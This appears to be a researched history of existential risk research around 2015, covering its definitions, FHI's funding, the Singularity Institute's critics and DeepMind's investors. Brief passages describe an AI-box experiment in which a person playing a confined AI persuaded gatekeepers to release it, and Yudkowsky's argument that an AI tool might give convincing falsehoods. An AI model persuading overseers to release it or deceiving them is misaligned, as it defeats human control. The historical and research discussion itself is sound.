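# Existential risk research around 2015: the people, the money and the ties to AI developers

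## What existential risk means and what counted as research on it

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Researchers study how such events might happen, how likely they are and what could prevent them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in 2002 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford three years later. By the mid-2010s a few dozen people worked on the subject in a handful of small institutes, mostly in Britain and the United States. They studied nuclear war and engineered diseases, but they focused most on artificial intelligence (AI), and some of them came to advise, fund or join the companies building it. A conference, an open letter, the first grant competition for AI safety and the founding of the company OpenAI all came in 2015.

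### The definition and three test cases

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted risks by scope and intensity. A risk's scope is personal, local or global, depending on whether it threatens one person, a local population or all of humankind. Its intensity is "endurable" if people can recover from the harm or find ways to live with it, and "terminal" if the harm kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly. For one person, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. For a local population, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is a global risk but an endurable one. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and their bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

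The words after "or" make this definition broader than extinction risk. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) explains why a definition based on extinction alone is inadequate. Humanity must die out some day, if only because the universe will run down, so only early extinction can count as the catastrophe. Extinction would also matter little if our descendants evolved into another species with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being. The larger problem is that such a definition leaves out futures in which people survive but little else of value does. Bostrom called sudden extinction a "bang" and gave these other futures names too. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops further; in a "shriek", an advanced civilisation realises only a small part of what was possible; and in a "whimper", a civilisation slowly loses whatever made it valuable.

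"Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term than "existential risk", and documents of the period use it with two different thresholds. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a web page for a 2008 book and conference, included an influenza pandemic with 10 million deaths, or $10 trillion of damage, but not an earthquake with 10,000 deaths. The institute saw no need to fix an exact threshold between them. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) used a much higher threshold. The foundation, financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, meant risks bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course, from a dramatic slowdown in living standards up to extinction.

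The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, which makes it a global catastrophe by the 2008 definition, though it is doubtful whether it meets Open Philanthropy's stricter one. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. A nuclear war counts as an existential risk only if it is big enough. Bostrom excluded an exchange between India and Pakistan but included an all-out war between the United States and Russia, because nobody could be sure that humanity would survive it. Probability here means the best estimate at the time, so the first atomic test was an existential risk, since some people feared that it would ignite the atmosphere, although physics later showed that it could not have.

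A pandemic that kills most people but leaves the rest able to rebuild is a global catastrophe by any definition, but it is not an existential one, however high the death toll. Extinction is hard to bring about because a catastrophe would have to remove virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, as ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species*. Whether a pandemic is existential therefore depends largely on whether the survivors recover. Greaves counts the same pandemic as existential if they stay at subsistence level permanently. There is little evidence on how likely recovery would be, but Bostrom worried that a collapsed civilisation might never recover because its predecessor had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals.

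The third case is a permanent global tyranny, in which nobody need die. Bostrom counted a repressive world government as an existential disaster if surveillance or mind control had made it impossible to overthrow, but considered a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years an endurable horror. A permanent tyranny could qualify without reaching any threshold of deaths or dollars, so existential catastrophes are not simply the worst global catastrophes by the 2008 page's measure. The case also exposes a weakness in the definition. Shortly after a takeover, nobody could know whether the regime would last, so if the term depends on how things turn out, nobody can apply it with confidence when it matters. Greaves leans towards a definition by expected value, in which an event qualifies if it sharply lowers the value one could reasonably expect of the future, but concedes that the argument for this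 is not conclusive.

The concept of existential risk included future generations from the start. In 2002 Bostrom described a global risk as one that affects the whole of humankind and its successors. The grid in the 2008 book, which Torres (2015) reproduced in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, labels the scope of existential risk "transgenerational", meaning that it covers every generation that could come to exist.

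### Parfit's comparison and the value of a long future

The case for treating these risks as a separate class goes back to a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984 and that Open Philanthropy reproduced. It compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the larger difference between the first and the second, but he thought the difference between the second and the third was very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last one per cent would prevent nearly all of human history. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* recounts that Henry Sidgwick had already concluded in 1874 that failing to prevent extinction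 would be the worst crime a utilitarian could conceive of.

Parfit was right that most people do not think human extinction is far worse than a near-extinction that allows recovery. For *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 members of the British and American public and British students. Respondents wanted human extinction prevented but did not find it uniquely bad. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when the species was an animal. A later study of Americans and Chinese, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found median estimates of 5 and 15 per cent for the chance of extinction this century. The typical respondent would have made prevention the very highest priority only if the chance were around 30 per cent. Researchers in the small institutes gave extinction a weight that few outsiders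 did, even those who thought it quite likely.

How much is at stake also depends on whether the annual risk of extinction eventually falls, which Parfit's comparison leaves out. Carl Shulman, a research associate at FHI, explained this in an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose notes were published as *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013). If the annual risk stays constant, the chance of survival shrinks exponentially over time. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year. At that rate civilisation lasts 1,000 years on average. It has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the first thousand years and about 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand. Parfit's billion years then add almost nothing to the expected value of preventing one disaster, because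 another would probably end civilisation long before they had passed.

So the argument has its full force only if the danger falls. Shulman gave several reasons why it might: technological surprises become rarer as technology nears its limits, violence has declined, settlements in space could not all perish together, and better surveillance could stop rogue actors. On balance, Shulman expected a civilisation descended from ours to exist in a million years. These are only reasonable conjectures, and much of the claimed value of the work depends on them.

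The standard objection accepts the arithmetic but holds that failing to bring future people into existence harms nobody, because someone who is never conceived is not deprived of anything. Philosophers call such views "person-affecting". If only people who live now count, the step from 99 to 100 per cent adds only the deaths of the last one per cent, and Parfit's ranking is reversed. Greaves observes that Parfit's conclusion follows naturally from totalism, the view that an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, and much less clearly from rival views. Views that put the relief of suffering far ahead of happiness may not support it either, and some writers think early human extinction would be a gain because of the harm humans do to animals. The economist William Nordhaus raised a practical objection, which Shulman passed on to GiveWell, that anyone who weighs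 future generations so heavily should also demand saving and investment at rates that people alive today would refuse.

Even people who accept this objection have reasons to reduce existential risk. A permanent tyranny would have victims, so many who are unconcerned about extinction would still consider it an existential catastrophe. A war or plague that caused extinction would kill everyone now living, which is reason enough for a good deal of prevention. The American judge Richard Posner argued in the 2008 book that cost-benefit analysis justified much more effort even on very weak assumptions about the value of humanity's survival. But on a person-affecting view, one can no longer claim that this work outranks nearly everything else. Shulman made much the same distinction. One can compare work on ordinary disasters with distributing bednets against malaria by counting lives and money,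 but the case for work on existential risk depends far more on how one values people who do not yet exist.

### Man-made risks against natural ones

The field's other premise was that the danger comes mainly from human activity. Bostrom reasoned that natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes were unlikely to wipe out humanity in the next century or two, because humans had survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. He saw no comparable record of survival for technologies that do not exist yet.

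*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) later used how long humans have survived to estimate limits on the risk of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been below one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that. The longer record of the genus *Homo* gives a likely bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century.

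That bounds only the natural risk. The comparison also needs a figure for man-made risk, and the figures in the literature rest almost entirely on judgement. Bostrom thought in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 estimates Hear This Idea reprints, put the total for the next hundred years at 1 in 6, with natural causes contributing 1 in 10,000, nuclear war 1 in 1,000, engineered pandemics 1 in 30 and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, 1 in 10. Shulman warned of a selection effect in such figures, because people who think the risks are large are more likely to write about them. Even so, the ranking of man-made risk above natural risk looks fairly safe, because Ord's table would have to overstate man-made risk more than a thousandfold for the two to be equal.

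### Why AI stood out

Bostrom's 2002 list of ways to go extinct, in rough order of probability, put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. He worried that designers would give a machine far cleverer than themselves the wrong goal. For example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem might turn the solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked. FHI's attention shifted toward AI from about 2009, and the institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its longest-serving members.

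In 2013 Shulman explained to GiveWell why a hostile AI could pose a greater existential risk than a more likely disaster. The existential risk from any hazard is the chance that the disaster happens multiplied by the chance that humanity never recovers from it. For most hazards, the chance of never recovering looks low. After a nuclear war, the soot settles, the cold becomes less deadly each year, and survivors can start again. A hostile AI would become more capable over time, so the survivors' position would get worse. In an invented example, a nuclear war with a 10 per cent chance of happening and a 1 per cent chance of preventing recovery contributes 0.1 per cent to existential risk. An AI disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening and a 50 per cent chance of preventing recovery contributes 0.5 per cent, which is five times as much even though the disaster is one tenth as likely.

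This argument is about the second number. It gives no reason to think that anyone will build such a system, let alone soon, and it assumes that people could not switch the system off early. Posner accepted that the danger might be severe but thought it distant, and recommended only research until the danger was better understood. That advice did little to discourage a small group with little money. Governments already spent billions of dollars a year on nuclear weapons policy, and Shulman expected diminishing returns there and thought some measures might backfire. There was no comparable spending on AI, and Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, named AI and nanotechnology as the risks without strong institutional support for research.

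### The kinds of work, and who did it under the name

Much of the early output was philosophy. FHI came to call its version "macrostrategy", the study of how actions today affect humanity's long-run prospects. Some of the work was about values and some about method. Ord, Anders Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand, for instance, studied safety assessments of particle accelerators and pointed out that when experts calculate a minute chance of disaster, such as one in a billion, the chance that the calculation itself contains a mistake is often larger, which makes the estimate less reliable than it looks.

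Technical AI safety asks how to build systems that do not cause serious harm. Around 2015, much of it was still conceptual. For example, the "orthogonality thesis" holds that high intelligence does not guarantee decent goals, and the "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that many different goals commonly lead to dangerous behaviour unless designers prevent it. There was less policy work. Ord and Nick Beckstead contributed a chapter on existential risk from new technologies to the 2014 report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. According to Sandberg, AI governance, the study of the laws and institutions that steer AI, became its own programme at FHI only in 2017.

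Work on single hazards was far older and larger. Specialists in nuclear arms, epidemics, asteroids and the climate had their own journals and funders and little reason to talk to one another. The Future of Humanity Institute argued for studying these hazards together because an asteroid strike, a huge eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and dust into the atmosphere, the same biases distort judgement about each hazard, and someone has to decide which most deserves additional money. Its 2008 book had 25 authors, and Baum thought a field was emerging from it.

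Few of those specialists adopted the label. In 2013 Shulman listed five groups that explicitly identified with existential risk: FHI; the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum had co-founded in the United States; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), then being set up in Cambridge; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California; and a programme at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A longer list covered people and organisations working on some aspect of global catastrophe, though typically not on existential risk. It included Martin Weitzman, an economist who studied extreme climate outcomes, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which had started a $200 million fund for biodefence and pandemic prevention in 2006. That fund was far larger than the combined budgets of the groups working on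 catastrophic risks in general, which Open Philanthropy put at a few million dollars a year.

One can therefore count the field by what people called themselves or by what they studied. CSER's bibliography goes by subject. It includes papers on ecological collapse and climate change, comparisons between risks, and philosophical discussion of the value of future lives, whether or not the people who wrote them would call themselves existential risk researchers. For nuclear war or infectious disease, the two methods give very different counts, and the "few dozen people" of 2015 were a tiny fraction of those doing relevant work. For catastrophic risk from AI, the two counts were probably close, because so few people outside these institutes were working on it.

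## The first institutes and their patrons, 2000 to 2012

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, is the oldest of the five groups on Shulman's list. It set out in 2000 to build a superhuman AI and only later turned to warning about one. One of its founders belonged to the same small online circle as Bostrom, whose Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) followed in 2005. FHI had the backing of a university and a rich benefactor, but for years it spent part of its time on work that its other funders wanted. The Singularity Institute was free to choose its own work but had to build a following of donors.

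### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

In the 1990s Bostrom joined the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to radically extend human life and abilities. Other members included Anders Sandberg, later one of FHI's first researchers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American who had left high school to study alone. Yudkowsky and Bostrom often corresponded, as Ough recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025).

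Extropians debated the "Singularity", the moment when machines cleverer than people would begin to design still cleverer ones. The writer Vernor Vinge had popularised the idea in 1993, and some members of the Extropian mailing list wanted the Singularity to come sooner. *LIST: Singularitarians*, a March 1999 post, announced a separate list for people who hoped to bring it about "as fast as possible". The new list's rules allowed only practical projects, not futuristic debate.

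Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, with the Atkinses' money. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's tax filings up to 2006 listed its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" meant having goals that would be good for people. According to an early announcement, preserved in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the staff were analysing AI designed to understand and rewrite itself, and were beginning to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". So the founders had some concern about safety from the start, though they saw it as part of building the AI.

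The emphasis then moved from building AI to preventing harm from it. The Wikipedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the change to 2005, and the wording in the tax filings changed in 2007. Ough writes that Yudkowsky's excitement about AI turned to terror. Some of the early work was far from academic. In three role-playing experiments between 2002 and 2005, Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk a human "gatekeeper" into releasing it. All three gatekeepers, the last of whom was Carl Shulman, gave in.

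Blogging brought the institute most of its following. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, started *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about rationality and the future. Sandberg counts it as part of FHI's early outreach. Yudkowsky wrote long series of posts for the blog, and these became the starting point for LessWrong, a forum that later hosted much of the discussion of AI risk. The institute also ran a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, became key funders of this early work on AI safety.

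### James Martin's gift

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy at Oxford by 2003. Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that James Martin planned to fund research on the future. Martin had made a fortune in information technology, written more than 100 books and lived on a private island in Bermuda. Bostrom took the idea of an institute to the university's development office. He remembers no single turning point after that, though FHI legend has it that the university seated him with Martin at a dinner and that Martin was "blown away".

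Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, which Ough calls the university's largest gift up to then. It paid for a new interdisciplinary school, now the Oxford Martin School, and FHI was one of its institutes. FHI received £1.3 million from the school up to 2012, less than 2 per cent of the gift. The school's funding at first covered a few people for three years. FHI would have struggled to raise even that elsewhere because, as Sandberg points out, academic funders prefer research with a track record and a clear disciplinary home, both of which FHI lacked when it began.

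FHI also had help from the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had opened in 2003. The two shared offices in Littlegate House, and practical ethics was broad enough to include research on the distant future. Bostrom wanted people who could work on problems that had no established method, and he hired three researchers. Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, started in January 2006. He and Bostrom lodged in the house of Derek Parfit, whose comparison of nearly total and total extinction underlay much of their subject.

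Another early recruit, Toby Ord, had trained in computer science before philosophy. In 2009 Ord and Will MacAskill, then a graduate student, began the work that led to Giving What We Can, an organization whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to charities they consider effective. It was an early part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The movement later supplied much of the money for work on existential risk.

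### FHI's income, source by source

Sandberg reports that between 2005 and 2016 FHI received 60 per cent of its funding from the Martin School, 20 per cent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors.

| Source | Period | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.30m | 31% |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.20m | 29% |
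| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.90m | 22% |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76m | 18% |
| Total | | £4.16m | 100% |

The Martin School's two grants total £2.5 million, or 60 per cent, and the other two shares are 20 per cent each, rounded to the nearest ten. A private donor gave £225,000 alongside the second grant, and it is unclear whether the £760,000 includes this. If it does not, the shares are 57, 21 and 22 per cent, which round to the same figures.

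The list omits the European Union's funding for the ENHANCE project, which ran from 2006 to 2008 and was FHI's first major piece of work. It also omits $1.8 million that FHI researchers won in the first grant competition for AI safety in 2015. The Martin School's share of FHI's total funding was therefore somewhat below 60 per cent.

The list looks nearly complete for 2013, at least. GiveWell recorded a budget of $1.1 million (about £700,000) that year, which covered the equivalent of 12 full-time staff, conferences and all of Oxford's overheads. The second Martin grant and the Amlin money come to about £625,000 a year if spread evenly over the years they covered, and private gifts could have supplied most of the rest.

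FHI also depended on Martin more heavily at the beginning than an eleven-year average suggests. Amlin paid nothing until 2013, and Martin's first grant averaged under £190,000 a year. If Martin had lost interest in, say, 2008, FHI had no other patron of that size to turn to.

### What the other funders wanted

ENHANCE was a study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement, and the Oxford researchers worked on the part about cognition. Sandberg describes producing the required "deliverables" while protecting space for the questions the researchers cared about more. There were only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt they had to write papers that other academics would consider respectable. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books.

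Some donors saw this variety as a lack of focus. A LessWrong defence of the institute that Sandberg quotes blamed it on a shortage of unrestricted funds, money that recipients can spend on their own priorities. It argued that the shortage forced FHI to do less relevant work to win academic grants, and that it would be unfortunate if donors then treated that work as a reason to give nothing. Shulman made the same complaint to GiveWell in 2013. FHI won grants reliably enough to survive, but they often pulled its research towards the funders' interests, and applying for them took a lot of time.

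Insurers relied on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes. Amlin worked with FHI to find out whether an error in a shared model could damage many firms at once, as shared mistakes about mortgages had done in the financial crisis. FHI researchers studied the biases and incentives involved, and the project ended in 2015 with a scoring system for this kind of risk. The work had some connection with FHI's interest in how experts misjudge rare disasters, but Sandberg concedes that it "was not a natural fit", and another Oxford institute took over the research.

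Some of the work FHI could get funded was also work it wanted to do. Insurance modelling was mostly a way to pay for other things, but Bostrom and Sandberg were transhumanists who had cared about human enhancement long before anyone paid them to study it. The European grant probably made enhancement a larger part of the early programme, but FHI would surely have done some of that work anyway. In 2007 it also held a workshop on whole brain emulation, the copying of a human mind into a computer, which led to a technical "roadmap" the following year.

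### The 2008 conference and the turn to AI

FHI brought its work on catastrophes together in a 2008 book and conference on global catastrophic risks. The book had chapters on asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology, and people at the conference estimated in a survey how likely the various disasters were. AI was one topic among several. Yudkowsky contributed a chapter on it, spoke at the conference and later wrote a paper with Bostrom. This work gave him a way into academic discussion, though he had no university post or degree.

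*Timeline of AI safety* places the founding of Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) between 2000 and 2012. GCRI had a wider remit than the other two institutes. According to GiveWell's notes, its research gave strong weight to existential risk but was not limited to it.

Bostrom began another book on existential risk in 2009. Its chapter on AI kept growing until it displaced the rest and became *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. By 2010 FHI was ending its work on cognitive enhancement, because its researchers had come to think enhancement would matter little in the coming years compared with catastrophic risks and AI. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference explicitly about AI. Attendees, who included AI developers such as Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind, could read an early draft of Bostrom's manuscript. The institute then hired Stuart Armstrong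 and Daniel Dewey as technical researchers.

In 2011 FHI secured the second Martin grant, for research on long-range technological change and its effects on society. That brief suited the study of AI far better than ENHANCE or the Amlin project did. Bostrom was already working on the book by then, so the grant helped the turn towards AI but did not start it. The same programme also produced a study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, unrelated to extinction, that became famous for the claim that automation might threaten 47 per cent of jobs.

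### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute faced harder questions from donors, above all from Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and met Shulman and others from the institute's circle that year. In a blog post, GiveWell (2010) described Karnofsky's view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. The following February, the institute's staff told Karnofsky (2011) about their projects, which included a plan for an expert panel to make sense of research on subjects such as diet.

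The full critique, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, appeared on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. In it, Karnofsky (2012) objected to the institute's argument, its record as an organisation, and a common reason for supporting it anyway.

The institute hoped to work out in advance how to give a superintelligence goals that would be good for people. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that it had succeeded, as far as anyone could tell, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people had checked the argument. He thought that switching the machine on would still end in catastrophe more than nine times out of ten. The proof might contain a mistake, its definition of safety might be wrong, or the machine's picture of the world might have a flaw that emerged only later, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment first. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive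 director, accepted that the task was extremely hard and said that the staff had spent years telling people so. Whether there was a safer alternative remained in dispute.

Karnofsky thought there was a safer kind of AI, which he called "tool AI". Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" would calculate the best action in the same way and then carry it out. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software could run as a tool, and that a highly intelligent tool would be much safer than an agent and could help people study the dangers of agents before they built one. The institute simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent. Karnofsky had tried out the argument a year earlier in an exchange with Tallinn that GiveWell (2011) published.

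Yudkowsky replied that the distinction between a tool and an agent sounds clearer in English than it would be in a program. A tool might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could tell by inspecting the sequence that it would work. If programmers rewarded the tool for explanations that people found convincing or welcome, it might produce convincing falsehoods. He argued that designing a safe tool would take much the same expertise as designing a safe agent. Plenty of software also acts without asking already, such as a car's stability control, which does not wait for the driver to approve each correction. This is a good argument for having specialists in AI safety. It is a weaker argument that a tool would be as dangerous as an agent, though Yudkowsky did not quite claim that.

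Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams to reach advanced AI built only tools, the seventh could still build an agent, because agents are more powerful. Karnofsky had already argued that a team willing to release an untested agent to seize power was unlikely to slow down to apply the institute's theory, so the remedy for such people was security. His argument addresses reckless teams, but not careful companies that build agents because customers find them useful. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky moved somewhat closer to the institute's view, because reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, had made it seem more likely that agents would be easier to build than tools.

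Karnofsky's last objection was that the argument depended on too specific a future. Specialised programs might transform the world long before general AI arrived, and the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals might then make no sense. He put the chance that the distinction would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant at over 90 per cent, and compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Muehlhauser answered that the institute wanted people expert enough to judge whatever designs appeared, rather than to bet on one theory. He said the case for having such experts did not depend on a sudden leap in AI. Karnofsky replied that a broader mission makes an organisation harder to hold to account, because donors have fewer specific results to check and so need more confidence in its staff. He had little confidence in the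 institute's staff.

The institute had published little research, and its staff spent much of their time writing blog posts and training people to reason better. They seemed to consider themselves unusually rational without the achievements to support that belief. No eminent expert had clearly endorsed their arguments. As far as Karnofsky could find, even Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom supporters cited, had not publicly agreed with the institute's specific views. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft, 22 per cent of the year's budget of $541,080.

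Muehlhauser conceded much of this criticism. The institute had lacked a strategic plan, a working donor database and proper bookkeeping. Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and become director that November, had since introduced monthly progress reports and arranged for three or four people to monitor the bank accounts. The staff expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all previous years combined. Most of these changes had begun before Karnofsky's critique appeared. The institute had also gone to court to recover the stolen money. According to the discussion under Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), the board had disclosed the theft even though it expected donors to punish the institute for doing so. The institute had still not had an independent audit.

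Supporters of the institute often told Karnofsky that with so much at stake, even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this as a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which someone extracts money by promising an enormous benefit that is very unlikely to arrive. If the reasoning were sound, anyone could claim unlimited funds by making the promised benefit large enough. Yudkowsky and other leading figures at the institute agreed that the reasoning was bad, but argued that the chance of a large effect was not tiny.

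Karnofsky still considered existential risk a promising cause, and advised donors who cared about it to save their money for better future organisations. Withholding funds might even improve the institute, though the evidence on that is mixed. Muehlhauser admitted that many of the reforms cost almost nothing and came from a beginner's handbook on running a charity, so a lack of money had not prevented them. But Yudkowsky pointed out that the institute had survived long enough to find Muehlhauser only because people kept donating.

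By 2016 Karnofsky thought that the institute was better run, and that he had read too much into the missing endorsements. He had assumed that experts stayed silent because they had strong counterarguments, but most AI researchers had never engaged with the question. The institute sold the Singularity Summit, took its new name and put more effort into mathematics. In October 2013 its staff were organising technical workshops, according to a conversation about its plans recorded by Open Philanthropy (2013). Yudkowsky's next task was to write up the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

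## Early ties to the founders of DeepMind, 2009 to 2014

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, came out of the same small community as the institutes that warned about AI. One of its three founders had been writing about the dangers of AI for years. Its first large investor, Peter Thiel, also funded the Singularity Institute's yearly conference, and two later investors, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, funded research on the risks. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), mainstream computer scientists paid these risks little attention before the open letter of January 2015.

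### Shane Legg's warnings

Shane Legg, a New Zealander, was working as a software engineer when he read a book by Ray Kurzweil and concluded that there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took the prediction seriously enough to begin a doctorate in 2003, according to a 2023 profile in TIME. His thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is a mathematical study of ideal agents that learn to act as well as possible in surroundings they know nothing about. The Singularity Institute's Canadian namesake awarded Legg a $10,000 prize. He also helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), AI that can do practically any mental task a person can.

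Legg shared the institute's worry but disagreed with its plan. In a 2009 blog post he wrote that the institute seemed to want a single, centrally coordinated project to build a provably safe system, and that relying on one project would almost certainly fail. He proposed something like a venture capital firm for AGI. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team came close to success, the effort would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

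That October, Legg ended a talk to about 50 people in London with what he called the "Halloween Scenario". Wood (2009) wrote it up two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a thousand trillion calculations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms for layered neural networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and the most promising would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. A program slightly less clever than a person might suddenly become much cleverer on such a machine. Legg expected there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI. Wood saw no easy way out. He thought it would be very hard to move researchers into safety work when they worked independently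 in many countries, and reckless to count on AGI arriving later.

In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He gave a probability of "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" that badly made AI would cause human extinction within about a year of reaching human level, but doubted that anybody had a good estimate. By then he had been building AGI at DeepMind for a year. One of his answers suggests how he reconciled that work with the risk. Asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before building it, he called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody can make a thing safe without knowing what it is or how it will work. One reader objected that people can study possible designs without setting out to build one. The same disagreement later divided researchers who joined AI developers from those who stayed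 outside.

### How Demis Hassabis reached Peter Thiel

Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer, and had earned a doctorate in neuroscience because he thought he needed to understand the brain before he could build AGI. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend from Hassabis's schooldays.

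DeepMind's founders needed money, and Hassabis wanted it from Thiel. Thiel and Kurzweil had started the Singularity Institute's yearly summit (Pueyo, 2018, *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*), and Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak there. In August 2010 he gave a talk in San Francisco on how neuroscience could guide the building of AGI. The DeepMind logo in the corner of his opening slide was the company's first public appearance. The journalist Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, calls the lecture an "alibi" for Hassabis, who needed one minute with Thiel.

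The institute's conference helped DeepMind, an AGI company, find its main early backer. Thiel gave £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. The company dates its official founding to 15 November 2010. Thiel did not invest to make AI safer. He had said at the 2009 summit that his biggest fear was the Singularity taking too long to arrive, not a robot uprising, because he thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline.

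Hassabis also met the Oxford researchers when he gave a talk at FHI's January 2011 conference on AI, two months after DeepMind's official founding. Sandberg includes a photograph of it. Bostrom's group therefore knew one of the leading AI developers personally before it hired its first technical safety researcher.

### Tallinn and Musk as investors

Tallinn, who had made his money from Skype, invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds through his investment fund, but not in the first. The fund ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He gave this account in a comment on a forum post, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, correcting the frequent description of him as one of DeepMind's first backers. He also served as a director of DeepMind, according to his biography at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

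Tallinn explained his reasons years later in an interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023): "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care." By then he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, including Anthropic, a later AI developer, hoping to steer the technology towards safety. Fortune (2020) instead reports that his experience as a DeepMind investor first alerted him to the danger. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though Tallinn was certainly engaged with the subject by 2011, when he debated "tool AI" with Karnofsky.

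Tallinn was meanwhile funding institutes that studied the risks. He co-founded two of them, CSER in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) near Boston, and gave to other organisations in the field. A critic could see a conflict of interest, since Tallinn stood to profit from a technology whose dangers his grantees were assessing. This is a weak worry in DeepMind's case because the sum was small relative to his wealth. A one per cent stake in a company sold for $600 million is worth $6 million, and Fortune cites an estimate of $900 million for Tallinn's fortune in 2019. The stake was also too small to give him control of DeepMind.

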